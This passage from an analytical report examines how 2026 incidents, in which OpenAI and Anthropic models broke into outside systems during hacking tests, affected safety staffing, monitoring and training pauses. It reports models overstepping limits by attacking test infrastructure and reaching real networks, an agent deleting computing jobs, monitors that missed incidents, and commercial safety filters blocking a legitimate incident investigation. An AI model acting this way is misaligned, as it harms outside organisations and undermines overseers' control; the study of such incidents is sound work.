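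Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had tampered with the public models and datasets on its site, and it did not report an outage. The intrusion was therefore closer to a confidentiality breach than to a ransomware attack, and the known staff work went into responding to it and adding controls afterwards. Under one of the new controls, a serious alert reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This will continue to take staff time because someone always has to be on call.

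Rebuilding infrastructure was probably the biggest job. Rob Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organization, reports that Hugging Face rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure from clean images (stored copies of software known to be safe). Responders could not tell leftover test code from malicious software, so replacing the machines was safer than clearing them one by one. Lee helped write the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which lists rebuilding and mass replacement of credentials among the measures that worked. Hugging Face's response team contributed to the post-mortem, so Lee's figure probably comes from people who did the work.

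Replacing a third of the infrastructure could take very different amounts of labour. A few engineers with good automation can replace hundreds of machines in a day, while setting them up by hand could take weeks. Hugging Face has not said how many people took part, how long they needed or what other work they put off.

### How AI shortened the investigation

The intruding models left a log of more than 17,000 actions. At one minute per action, one person would need about 283 hours to read it, or about seven 40-hour weeks. Hugging Face had AI agents go through the log to reconstruct the order of events, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours, when such work usually takes days.

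The SANS Institute's *Stop Freaking Out and Start Fixing Things*, a summary of a panel discussion on the incident, gives a more modest figure of about a day to reconstruct timelines across different systems, compared with three or four days before AI. The two accounts may refer to different parts of the investigation. Both rely on comparisons with past experience, because nobody investigated the same intrusion without AI.

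Saving two or three days matters most at the start of an incident, when responders don't yet know what the intruder reached and the whole company may be waiting for them. It would have made little difference to the months of repairs in Ireland. Nothing in Hugging Face's account suggests that AI also sped up the rebuild or the replacement of credentials.

Hugging Face nearly lost this advantage. It first sent the log to leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the filters could not distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. The team switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on the company's own machines, which also kept the exposed credentials in-house. Hugging Face does not say how much this delayed the analysis. It now advises others to test a model they can run themselves before they need one.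 OpenAI has since added Hugging Face to a programme that gives defenders access to its models for security work.

AI developers can use their own models to investigate an incident. OpenAI used AI to review millions of records of past model behaviour, far more than its staff could have read, and to search its research systems for weaknesses. This saves labour but uses computing power that could otherwise run experiments. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that outside experts estimated the investigation's computing costs at between $4 million and $15 million. These estimates leave out salaries, lawyers and the cost of delayed research.

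### How OpenAI stopped and restarted its research

OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on July 19, and the next day staff found evidence linking the company's models to the intrusion. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes a "whole-of-company response", in which teams from different parts of the company reported regularly to executives. Outside lawyers and the security company CrowdStrike also helped. "Whole-of-company" suggests that many departments took part, but it is as vague as Okta's "all hands on deck" and could describe a few people from each department or hundreds working full time.

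OpenAI is more specific about which work it stopped. The table combines its technical report with its later posts.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI stopped, restarted or decided |
|---|---|
| July 20 | Blocked ExploitGym, the hacking test the models had been taking, and cut off outside network access for workloads in the affected research environment |
| July 23 | Reported that it had shut down all workloads using the family of research models involved, and locked their weights |
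| July 25 | Ended all training and use of the main model involved, and of models derived from it |
| Between July 20 and August 18 | Halted reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks |
| August 7 | Decided that Astra, an upcoming model, might have critical hacking abilities |
| August 18 | Still had many Astra workloads paused and its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold |
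| August 28 | Restarted the large run |
| September 1 | Was still holding back some smaller experimental runs |

The model whose training ended on July 25 was a research prototype that OpenAI had never planned to release, so the company lost an experiment but did not delay a product. The halt to reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results, affected models planned for release.

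OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company first paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. Staff soon restored a more limited and secure way to run code, then reviewed each workload to decide whether it could safely resume. Some restarted under the new controls, while others needed changes first.

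Clearing workloads one at a time is slow, but it lets a company restart the safest or most important work early. By August 18, OpenAI was moving safety and alignment workloads to its new, more secure systems before other research. It has not said when it began giving them priority, so safety research may have been delayed along with everything else at first.

Most of this was a precautionary pause. Responders had to rebuild part of the research infrastructure because the models had compromised that too, but OpenAI's products kept working, other research continued, and no customer data was affected. OpenAI acknowledged in its first announcement, on July 21, that the strict new controls came "at the cost of research velocity".

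### The Astra model as a second reason

The intrusion was one reason for the pauses. Another concerned Astra, a model that had no part in the intrusion. On August 7, OpenAI concluded that Astra might meet the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. A model at that level can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

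According to Forlini, the framework already committed OpenAI to pausing development if a model reached that threshold. Three days after the finding, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that the company was pausing parts of its work on Astra. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but its own post and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) both give the Astra finding and the intrusion as background to the changes.

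The dates help separate the two causes. In July, before the Astra finding, OpenAI blocked the hacking test, shut down the research models and stopped the riskiest workloads, and it gave the intrusion as the reason. Those steps can count as effects of the incident. The long hold on the largest run is much harder to attribute to the intrusion. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the runs held back longest as training for future versions of Astra, so the company would probably have delayed them even if nobody had broken into Hugging Face.

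The two-week halt falls in between. OpenAI's August post cites both reasons, while its September post says only that the halt came after the incident. If the Astra finding would have led to a similar halt a few weeks later, the intrusion mostly changed when the halt happened. We can't test this because we can't observe what OpenAI would have done after finding Astra's abilities if there had been no intrusion.

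### The safety work that stopped

The incident stopped some core safety work. OpenAI had used ExploitGym to measure how well models could hack and to decide which safeguards they needed before release, but the test was unavailable after July 20. OpenAI also did not automatically allow lower-risk hacking tests to resume. This is more direct evidence than anything Okta or Microsoft disclosed, because the suspended work was safety testing and OpenAI stopped it in response to a specific incident.

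The gap in testing may have been short. OpenAI had preliminary evidence about Astra's hacking ability by August 7, 18 days after it blocked ExploitGym, although some of that evidence may have come from earlier tests. By September 1 it had run Astra on public and private hacking tests, built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and had experts assess the model against a well-protected browser and operating system. Testing for hacking ability had therefore resumed in some form within about six weeks of the block. OpenAI has not said whether every planned test took place.

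Other safety research was probably delayed too. On August 18, four weeks after the discovery, a "significant number" of Astra workloads were still paused until staff could move them to the new systems. OpenAI said it was moving safety and alignment workloads first, which implies that some of them were still waiting. Mia Glaese, who leads safety and alignment research at OpenAI, said that month, "We are very far from everything running back to normal," according to the news site Forkast.

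Whether the delays could have harmed anyone depends partly on how long OpenAI delayed Astra's release. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and its release while it strengthened and tested the safeguards. But the original release date isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether the release was delayed by as much as the testing. A later release also wouldn't make up for delays to alignment research unrelated to Astra.

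OpenAI's safety researchers, like the clinicians in Guadeloupe, were working without their usual tools, though OpenAI had withdrawn the tools deliberately. The documented losses come from this pause. Response work may well have taken up the researchers' time too, but none of OpenAI's posts describes a safety test that stopped because the testers were busy with the response.

### The safety work that expanded

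OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it had "redirected staff to work on security, safety, and alignment". If incidents mainly drained safety teams, one would expect the opposite. But this is a single sentence, and OpenAI doesn't say how many staff moved, how they were divided among the three areas, which teams they came from or how long they would stay. If nearly all of them went to network security, alignment research might have gained nobody.

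OpenAI may also have hired people for cyber defence. Its president, Greg Brockman, said the company had been "staffing up" in that area, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). His remark doesn't make clear whether this began before the incident.

The expansion of monitoring is better documented. OpenAI uses AI systems to check its models' written reasoning and actions for signs of deception, data theft or attempts to get around safeguards. Before the incident, it mainly monitored the uses it considered riskiest, and the monitors did not cover the tests that led to the intrusion. It now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tool use by models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. For Astra, the requirement covers all tool use.

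OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. The company made this estimate after improving the monitors' ability to recognise the behaviour seen in this incident, so the monitors might be worse at detecting new kinds of behaviour. Even so, extending monitoring to tests that had none is a clear increase in core safety work.

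OpenAI is also expanding its alignment training. It is adding impossible tasks, in which the model should stop or ask for clarification, and tasks that teach models to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources. The company says many of its methods were in development well before July, so the incident seems to have sped up existing plans more than it created new ones. That is still evidence against the idea that the incident displaced those plans.

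One new safety test came directly from the incident. OpenAI staff used the hardest ExploitGym tasks to check whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 per cent of the simulated tests without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety document OpenAI published on September 3, explains how this test relates to Astra's training. Six days later, OpenAI revised the document to say more about the limits of its alignment tests, including that a model that shows no failures in them may still be unreliable elsewhere. OpenAI evidently still had people to test the model and write up the results, although they may have had to drop other projects to do it.

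The incident probably helped safety teams because OpenAI's own models had broken the rules, so finding out why was itself alignment research. Investigators studied how the behaviour had developed during training, and other staff could use the findings to change that training. Alignment researchers would learn much less from a breach in which an intruder copied a company's files. OpenAI's response is therefore weak evidence that a more ordinary breach would also lead a developer to expand safety work.

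Some of the burden fell on safety researchers elsewhere. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, sent its chief scientist to OpenAI's offices to study the models' behaviour, together with two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models. They worked there over six days in total, which comes to at most 18 person-days on site:

3 people × 6 days = 18 person-days

The independent assessors took no payment from OpenAI and spent additional time writing their report. Their time is one of the few staff-time figures from the response, and they don't work for the company. The research they would otherwise have done that week may also be a loss to AI safety, although assessing such an unusual incident may have been a better use of their time. The incident also prompted Anthropic to review its own model tests.

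### The continuing cost of monitoring

OpenAI puts the overhead of the new monitoring at roughly 20 per cent of the inference computing it monitors. Inference means running a model, as opposed to updating its weights. The figure therefore doesn't mean that OpenAI's research as a whole became 20 per cent more expensive. If, to take an invented share, the monitored work used half of the company's research computing, monitoring would add 10 per cent to the total:

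0.5 × 20% = 10%

The overhead also varies a lot between workloads. It applies to safety tests as well as product research, so a safety team with a fixed computing budget might have to run fewer experiments. A larger budget would avoid this, but OpenAI hasn't said whether its safety teams received one.

The new system also interrupts staff. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitors detect worrying activity. The most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams at any hour. If those teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, the rules require them to pause the activity.

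The time this takes depends mainly on the number of alerts, which OpenAI has not published. If one person from each of the three teams spent the full 30 minutes on every alert, ten alerts a week would take 15 staff-hours. A hundred would take 150, or nearly four full-time jobs, not counting lost sleep or the time people need to return to their other work. The work would fall to specialists who can judge a model's behaviour quickly, and they are presumably in demand for other safety work.

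Answering these alerts is core safety work, but this urgent monitoring could crowd out slower research by the same people. The rule to pause when in doubt limits the pressure on staff, because they don't have to solve a difficult case within half an hour. OpenAI is also working on systems that would stop severe incidents automatically, which could reduce the need for people to respond at night.

These interruptions could also save work later. An OpenAI team noticed some of the models' disallowed behaviour in late May, and the company admits that some early signs should have prompted it to respond sooner. A few hours of investigation then might have prevented weeks of stopped research, just as acting sooner might have spared the Irish health service most of its repairs.

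### What OpenAI has not disclosed

OpenAI wrote on August 18 that meeting its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". "Frontier research" could include alignment research as well as work on more capable models, and OpenAI didn't say how much each was delayed.

The most important missing information is how many staff-hours each team spent on the response and what those people would otherwise have done. The federal department that counted 33,000 hours on Log4j shows that organisations can record at least the total. A list of the safety evaluations and alignment experiments that OpenAI paused, with the dates each one stopped and resumed, would also help. Outsiders could then work out how long safety research waited compared with everything else, and whether putting it first made much difference.

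Nobody outside the company appears to have checked these parts of its account. OpenAI says CrowdStrike validated key findings about the intrusion, but that is different from auditing how the company used its staff. The researchers from METR and Redwood concentrated on the models' behaviour between July 7 and July 13, and did not cover OpenAI's investigation process or its planned repairs.

The most recent detailed account of the restart seems to be OpenAI's post of September 1. By then the two-week halt was long over, and the large reinforcement learning run had been going for four days, having restarted 39 days after OpenAI linked its models to the intrusion. Astra was close to release, although OpenAI planned to limit access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities at first. Some smaller experimental runs were still paused, and OpenAI does not appear to have announced when the last of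 them resumed. It also hasn't said whether ExploitGym is running again in its original form or whether the new tests have replaced it.

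## Anthropic's security work and evaluation pauses in 2026

Anthropic twice redirected many of its staff in 2026. In early April it began a company-wide security effort that took about 150 engineers off product work. In late July it stopped testing its models' hacking ability after finding signs that they might have reached the internet during the tests. The next day it established that models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and it also paused some training in response. The July halt to testing interrupted core safety work, as OpenAI's had. The April effort probably moved more people, but Anthropic says it acted before any incident forced it to, and the staff it mentions came from product development and model training.

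### The April security effort

Anthropic described the effort in a post on August 31. Its security team had concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Claude Mythos, a new model, was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Employees were also using autonomous AI agents at a scale the usual access controls were not built for, and the company was adding infrastructure quickly.

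The team therefore directed the whole company to harden its defences, "superseding other work (including research) where necessary". The 150 product engineers moved to work on security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers moved from pretraining (the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text) or reinforcement learning to safeguards and security. Product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before it returned to its usual work, and most had done so by early summer.

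Okta had set aside 90 days for its security sprint, whereas Anthropic set exit criteria. A fixed period limits how long other work has to wait, even if the security work is unfinished. Exit criteria make the security work more likely to be finished, but nobody knows in advance how long it will take. Anthropic has not published its criteria or said when the last teams returned to their usual work.

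If all 150 engineers had stayed for three months, the total would be:

150 engineers × 3 months = 450 engineer-months

That figure is more than twice the roughly 200 person-months that one US federal department spent on the Log4j flaw. It excludes the researchers, whose number Anthropic has not given.

The effort reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data. Computing clusters now block outbound traffic by default, and internal services have to verify each other's identity. Some of these controls could slow research a little, for example when an experiment needs a blocked connection. Anthropic does not estimate the size of this slowdown.

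Anthropic reassigned the engineers in the spring, so their lost product work did not result from the incidents that the company discovered in July. Some press accounts give the impression that the reassignment followed those incidents. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* describes the company as "reallocating resources" and lists the move alongside the summer's pauses. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that Anthropic "is seconding" the engineers. The mistake is understandable, because Anthropic introduced its August post as an account of changes from the past month.

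### Whether an earlier incident prompted it

Anthropic calls the April effort proactive. A leak or intrusion shortly beforehand would cast doubt on that, and there are a few candidates.

The incident that best matches the timing of the security effort is an accidental leak of a draft about Claude Mythos, apparently in late March. FoxxeLabs' *Major AI Safety Breaches Discovered as Anthropic's New 'Claude Mythos' Model Leaks* reports that the draft described the model's unusual ability to find unknown security flaws. The leak may have made the effort more urgent by revealing to attackers what Anthropic had. However, FoxxeLabs is a weak source, and only timing links the leak to the security effort.

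A second incident seems to have happened too late to have prompted the security effort. In April, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained a key to several models, including Mythos Preview. They could use the models but did not get the weights. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, reports that they could reach Mythos Preview for about two weeks and that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. If the contractors got the key in April and kept access until Anthropic contained the problem, Anthropic can't have known before the middle of the month, when the security effort was already under way.

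Anthropic's own models had also gained unauthorised access to an outside system in January, but the company did not find out until August.

The April effort is therefore best treated as prevention, although Anthropic is the only source for its reasons. It still displaced engineers' product work, because the company paused most new features in response to the possibility of an attack. The amount of work displaced is therefore not a measure of how much an actual breach would displace.

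### Who moved, and from which work

Some core safety work gained people in April, because researchers moved from model training to safeguards. It is harder to tell whether other safety work lost people, because "other work (including research)" could cover alignment research, and Anthropic does not say whether any alignment researchers moved.

Moving people out of reinforcement learning could also affect safety, because a badly designed training environment can reward a model for cheating. Anthropic has found that such defects contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour. Its alignment and reinforcement learning teams work together to fix them, so a researcher who leaves reinforcement learning may also stop doing some safety work.

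By spring 2026, Anthropic was already producing environments faster than it could check them, and staff could not keep up with the problems its automated reviews had flagged. In April the company froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. One group of staff rebuilt the system while the people who had made the environments tested and repaired them. They flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use and returned them to use only after fixing them.

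Anthropic froze part of its model development because its quality checks had fallen behind, not because of an intruder, and used the time to catch up. The freeze is good evidence that the security effort did not simply take staff and resources away from safety teams, because a large piece of safety work went ahead in the same month.

Human reviewers still sometimes dismissed real defects as false alarms during these checks, which left flawed environments in training for longer. Anthropic suspects that flaws in the checks contributed to the summer's incidents. It attributes the strain on the checks to the growing number of environments, and nothing in its account suggests that reviewers moved to security. If they had, weaker checks would be a plausible way for the security effort to have done harm.

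Anthropic's monitoring of AI agents inside the company offers another check. In an April risk update on Mythos Preview, Anthropic described how much of the agents' activity its automated monitors covered and how many cases its researchers then examined. The table compares that description with the one from August, as ai.rud.is reports it.

| Monitoring of internal AI use | April 2026 | August 2026 |
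|---|---|---|
| Sample of consequential actions by common coding agents | 25% | 25% |
| Sample of other internal traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Model used for these checks | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.8 |
| Cases researchers reviewed by hand each week | About 50 | About 50 |

If the security effort had pulled many of these researchers away, the number of cases they reviewed would probably have fallen. It stayed the same, but this is weak evidence because the figure is approximate and Anthropic may have carried it over from one document to the next. If employees were using more agents, the same 50 reviews would also cover a smaller share of the activity.

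The clearest known delay was to the experimental security research project that Anthropic postponed in May. The company has not reported a similar delay to an alignment project.

### The July review

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar behaviour. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic stopped all its evaluations of hacking ability that day, after finding records in which a model might have reached the internet. By July 24 it had identified three incidents. On July 27 it notified the affected organisations and Irregular, the company that built the tests, and on July 30 it published its findings.

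The review covered 141,006 evaluation runs. At one minute per run, one person would have needed about 2,350 hours, or 59 weeks at 40 hours a week. Anthropic finished in two days because AI agents did the searching.

The search was fast but incomplete. In a September assessment, Anthropic reported that it had missed a set of transcripts (the records of what a model did and wrote) from tests that also had internet access. Staff found them in August while preparing material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, the one from January. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that it flagged:

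9.2 million minutes ÷ 60 ÷ 2,000 hours a year ≈ 77 years of work for one person

This estimate again assumes one minute per transcript. No developer could spare that much staff time for a single review, so nobody would have attempted the wider search without AI. The search found no further incidents of similar or greater severity.

People still had to work out why the models had behaved as they did. Researchers reran parts of the incidents with altered evidence, examined the models' internal workings and built tests to see whether newer models would do the same. This is alignment research, and some of the tests are now part of Anthropic's pre-release checks. The response interrupted core safety work but also created more of it, as it did at OpenAI. Anthropic has not said how many researchers took part or what work they put aside.

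In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September, it had concluded that the models had disregarded evidence that they were on the real internet and had acted recklessly. It acknowledged that its earlier claims about what the models believed had been too strong, and said its early analysis had been limited because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

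### What stopped and what resumed

The pauses affected both safety testing and model training. The table gives their status when Anthropic published its August post.

| Work | What Anthropic stopped | Status on August 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Its own tests of hacking ability | All of them, on July 23; it later called the pause brief | Running again with new safeguards |
| Outside tests of unreleased models' hacking ability | Paused after the incidents | Resumed under new rules |
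| Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for unreleased models | Paused for several weeks | Most reinforcement learning had resumed; some environments were waiting for manual review or a better monitor |

In the first two rows, a precautionary pause clearly displaced core safety work. Anthropic's research systems had not failed, but the company told Axios that it paused the training environments to gain time to deploy real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the isolated systems in which models run.

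The loss was probably smaller than "all cyber evaluations" suggests. Both kinds of testing were running again within 39 days, and alignment assessments of other behaviour did not have to stop. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, was still testing Mythos 5. It ran one hacking challenge 122 times on several companies' models between July 25 and 28, after Anthropic had stopped its own tests, according to ai.rud.is. The institute's testing led to a separate incident, which it reported on August 4. The pause on outside tests of unreleased models may not have applied to Mythos 5, because invited organisations were already using it.

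As at OpenAI, the pause could have done harm if a model went into wider use before its delayed tests were finished. Anthropic's posts don't mention any such model, but they also don't give the date internal testing resumed or list the tests staff missed, so such a case could have gone unnoticed.

Anthropic used the pause to build a monitor that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It also moved its riskiest tests to more strongly isolated systems. These measures should take little staff time per test if false alarms are rare.

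The new rules for outside testers could slow safety testing for longer. Before each evaluation, testers must verify that the environment is sealed, let the model look for weaknesses in it under close human supervision, and confirm that the task has a solution. They must also monitor the test continuously. A large institute can probably absorb this work, but a small research group might run fewer tests. The rules apply to partners who test unreleased models with reduced safeguards, so they don't affect most researchers who use Anthropic's public models.

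ITPro has also reported that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the UK institute, the first time it had left the institute out of pre-release testing. This reduced outside safety testing whatever the reason, but it would count as displacement only if the incidents led to the decision.

### The gap in evaluation monitoring

Anthropic later wrote of the spring effort, "What this work missed was evaluations". The biggest omission was tests run by outside partners. The company had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but it generally checked only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The dates suggest that this problem began before the security push, which makes it less likely that the push caused it by drawing attention away from safety testing.

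Anthropic published the first version of its Mythos Preview risk update on April 7, just as the security effort was starting. In it, the company disclosed that its main automated monitoring did "not cover reinforcement learning and most evaluations" and warned that its sandboxes were sometimes misconfigured. The January incident is even stronger evidence, because it happened more than two months before the effort began and nobody noticed it at the time.

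The security effort therefore did not create the gap, although it may have delayed a fix. Anthropic had about 150 extra engineers working on security, reliability and privacy for much of the spring, and after July it needed less than six weeks to build and deploy a monitor for its tests. It probably could have built the monitor earlier if it had made evaluations a priority. But an emergency can speed up such work, and engineers knew from the July incidents what to look for.

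Anthropic understandably put other systems first. Its hacking tests ran on separate infrastructure without access to sensitive internal systems or customer data. An intruder there could not have stolen the model weights, and the targets were supposed to be fictional. Anthropic now accepts that a capable model can threaten others even when it has no access to anything valuable.

Extending after-the-fact monitoring to evaluations in April might have exposed some incidents sooner but still missed the most worrying one. Anthropic later tried its new monitors on the three incidents it had studied in depth. The monitors that block actions in real time reliably caught the behaviour, but those that review a model's reasoning afterwards missed the most worrying incident because that reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated.

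A similar gap also predates the security effort. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters for biological-weapons requests blocked nothing in the traffic from companies that supply human feedback on its models. The gap covered about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges, according to ai.rud.is. The setting that disabled the filters also stopped the system from recording what they would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse. Like the evaluation gap, this one arose where outside companies worked with Anthropic's models, and staff could easily have assumed that somebody else was checking.

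Showing that the security effort displaced evaluation monitoring would require evidence that someone had planned to extend the monitoring but then had to work on something else. A warning that staff set aside because they were busy would also help. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, asked Anthropic whether anyone had warned it of such a risk, whether anyone had seen unusual activity in the tests before July 23, and who was responsible for reviewing the network logs. In a September 2 letter, Casar complained that the company had not fully answered the first question and had not addressed the others.

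### Later risk reports and outside reviews

In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited the recent cybersecurity incidents and was not slowing development broadly. The higher estimate reflects what the incidents revealed about the models and is not evidence that safety teams had lost staff.

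The report also describes an employee's AI agents that ran outside the monitoring system on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Staff discovered the agents because one of them deleted many computing jobs, according to ai.rud.is. Gaps in monitoring therefore extended beyond evaluations. By the end of August, Anthropic had expanded its monitoring to most other internal uses of its most capable models as agents, so the July incidents seem to have led to more of this safety work.

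Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the misalignment section of the report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They tended to agree that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact their review, but it made no redactions and they did not change their conclusions. The review supports the view that monitoring was a weak point, but it does not cover which staff had moved or why.

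METR's separate investigation of the incidents could reveal more. Under an agreement that Anthropic announced in September, METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who may share confidential information. Employees could tell METR whether anyone proposed monitoring the evaluations before July, and whether the security effort was the reason the monitoring did not happen. The agreement initially lasts eight weeks and can be extended.

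## What a theft of model weights would demand of safety staff

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of anyone stealing a frontier developer's unreleased weights. In the known cases where outsiders broke into developers' systems or used models without permission, they got messages, code or temporary use of a model. Any estimate of what a weight theft would demand of safety staff therefore has to be based on the tasks that would follow it. Security staff and lawyers could do most of these tasks, but judging what the stolen model can do without its safeguards would require safety staff and could occupy a few specialists for months.

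### The public record

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review published in February, found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. None of the incidents made public in 2026 seems to have been such a theft either.

This is weak evidence that no theft has happened. A developer may not notice that someone has copied its weights, and one that does notice may keep quiet, as OpenAI did for more than a year after an intrusion in 2023.

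People can also copy a model's abilities without its weights, by collecting its outputs and training another model on them. This is called distillation, and in September 2026 three American security agencies warned that Chinese AI companies were doing it (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). Distillation doesn't require a break-in, so it calls for steady monitoring of customer accounts more than for an emergency response.

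### The nearest incidents

In early 2023, a hacker got into an internal forum for OpenAI employees. OpenAI told its staff and board that April but did not tell the public or the FBI, according to Digital Trends. The company's reasons were that the hacker had stolen no user or partner data and seemed to be a private individual with no ties to a foreign power. After The New York Times made the intrusion public, Hollingworth (2024) reported in *2023 OpenAI hack revealed* that one employee had warned that future incidents could seriously affect national security. Nobody has said how many people worked on the response. Not briefing outside authorities would have kept the response smaller, but a company that had lost the weights of a dangerous model could hardly give the same reasons for staying silent.

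The second incident involved Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability. Members of a private online forum began using it on the day Anthropic announced its limited release, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). They got in through an outside contractor's environment, and Anthropic found no sign that they had reached its own systems. This is probably the April incident that Anthropic described in its August Risk Report, since both accounts involve contractors and the timing fits.

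Anthropic could contain the incident quickly because the intruders were using the model on systems they did not control, so the company could cut them off. A thief with the weights would keep the model. The investigation took longer, and its full scope was still unclear on April 22, when Jungco (2026) described it in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*. By then Australia's central bank was discussing the implications for the financial system with other authorities. Anthropic has not said how many staff the response took, or whether any came from safety teams.

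The third incident happened in June 2026 and became public in September. Researchers from Hacktron, a small security company, broke into an internal OpenAI code repository to show that it was possible. There were three researchers (CBS News, *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*), and they reported the problem on June 24 (SiliconANGLE, *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude*, 2026). OpenAI fixed its part of the problem about 14 hours later and paid a $6,500 reward. The researchers deliberately avoided looking at sensitive information (Malwarebytes, *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI*, 2026).

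The Wall Street Journal's sources said the repository contained OpenAI's "algorithmic secrets". OpenAI says its main code repository, which may be the same one, does not hold model weights or critical details of its models, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026).

Those 14 hours are a poor guide to the response to a real theft. A thief would not tell OpenAI what they had done, as the Hacktron researchers did, so the company would have to discover the theft itself. OpenAI would also have wanted to check whether anyone else had used the same flaws earlier, and it has not said how long that took.

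Other incidents have come from mistakes and insiders. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool Claude Code in March 2026. In October, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room.

The only staffing figure in this record concerns security work. One unnamed person familiar with the matter told Reuters that in August an OpenAI executive reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure, AsiaOne reports. The person did not say how many engineers that was. The reassignment followed the July break-in at Hugging Face, so it can't be an effect of the Hacktron incident alone. Still, the figure suggests that OpenAI drew much of the extra security labour from production engineering.

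Months before the July incident, two OpenAI employees warned executives about security, but the executives did not act, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The executives said tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time.

### Who would do the work after a theft

The table lists the tasks roughly in the order they would start, although several would overlap. Developers don't appear to have published staffing plans for a weight theft. The public version of Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals for preventing a theft but doesn't describe the aftermath, though the company leaves out details that might help attackers. The division of labour in the table is therefore a judgement based on the skills each task needs.

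| Task | Security staff | Safety staff | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm what the thief took | Lead | Compare suspicious models with the original | Preserve evidence |
| Contain the intrusion and replace credentials | Lead | Little to do, but may lose access to models | Advise on interviews with staff |
| Judge what the model can do without safeguards | Provide secure computers | Lead | Little to do |
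| Notify governments | Describe the intrusion | Explain the danger | Lead |
| Decide on releases | Say whether the systems are secure | Assess the risk for the executives who decide | Advise on contracts and legal duties |
| Rebuild access rules | Lead | Explain what access their research needs | Review the rules |

### Confirming and containing the theft

Security investigators would first search the company's records for signs that the weights were copied. This can take many months, as Microsoft's investigation of its stolen signing key did. Anthropic is planning central records of AI development, which could shorten such a search.

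If a suspected copy of the model appeared elsewhere, people who understand models would have to help determine whether it came from the stolen weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes research on telling whether one model derives from another and on marking weights with identifying patterns. Making these methods work on modified models is an open problem, so a reliable answer might take a few researchers weeks.

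Blocking the thieves' access and replacing credentials are ordinary security work, but they don't disable the stolen copy. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a proposal for handling incidents with frontier models, suggests that companies renting out computing power could trace a stolen model and switch it off. This might work against criminals who rent their computers, but it would be little help against a government that runs the model in its own data centres.

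Containment could still take a lot of safety staff's time if the company locked the weights, as OpenAI did with its research models in July. Researchers who inspect a model's internal workings would have to stop, but those who test it by asking it questions could continue if the company kept it running.

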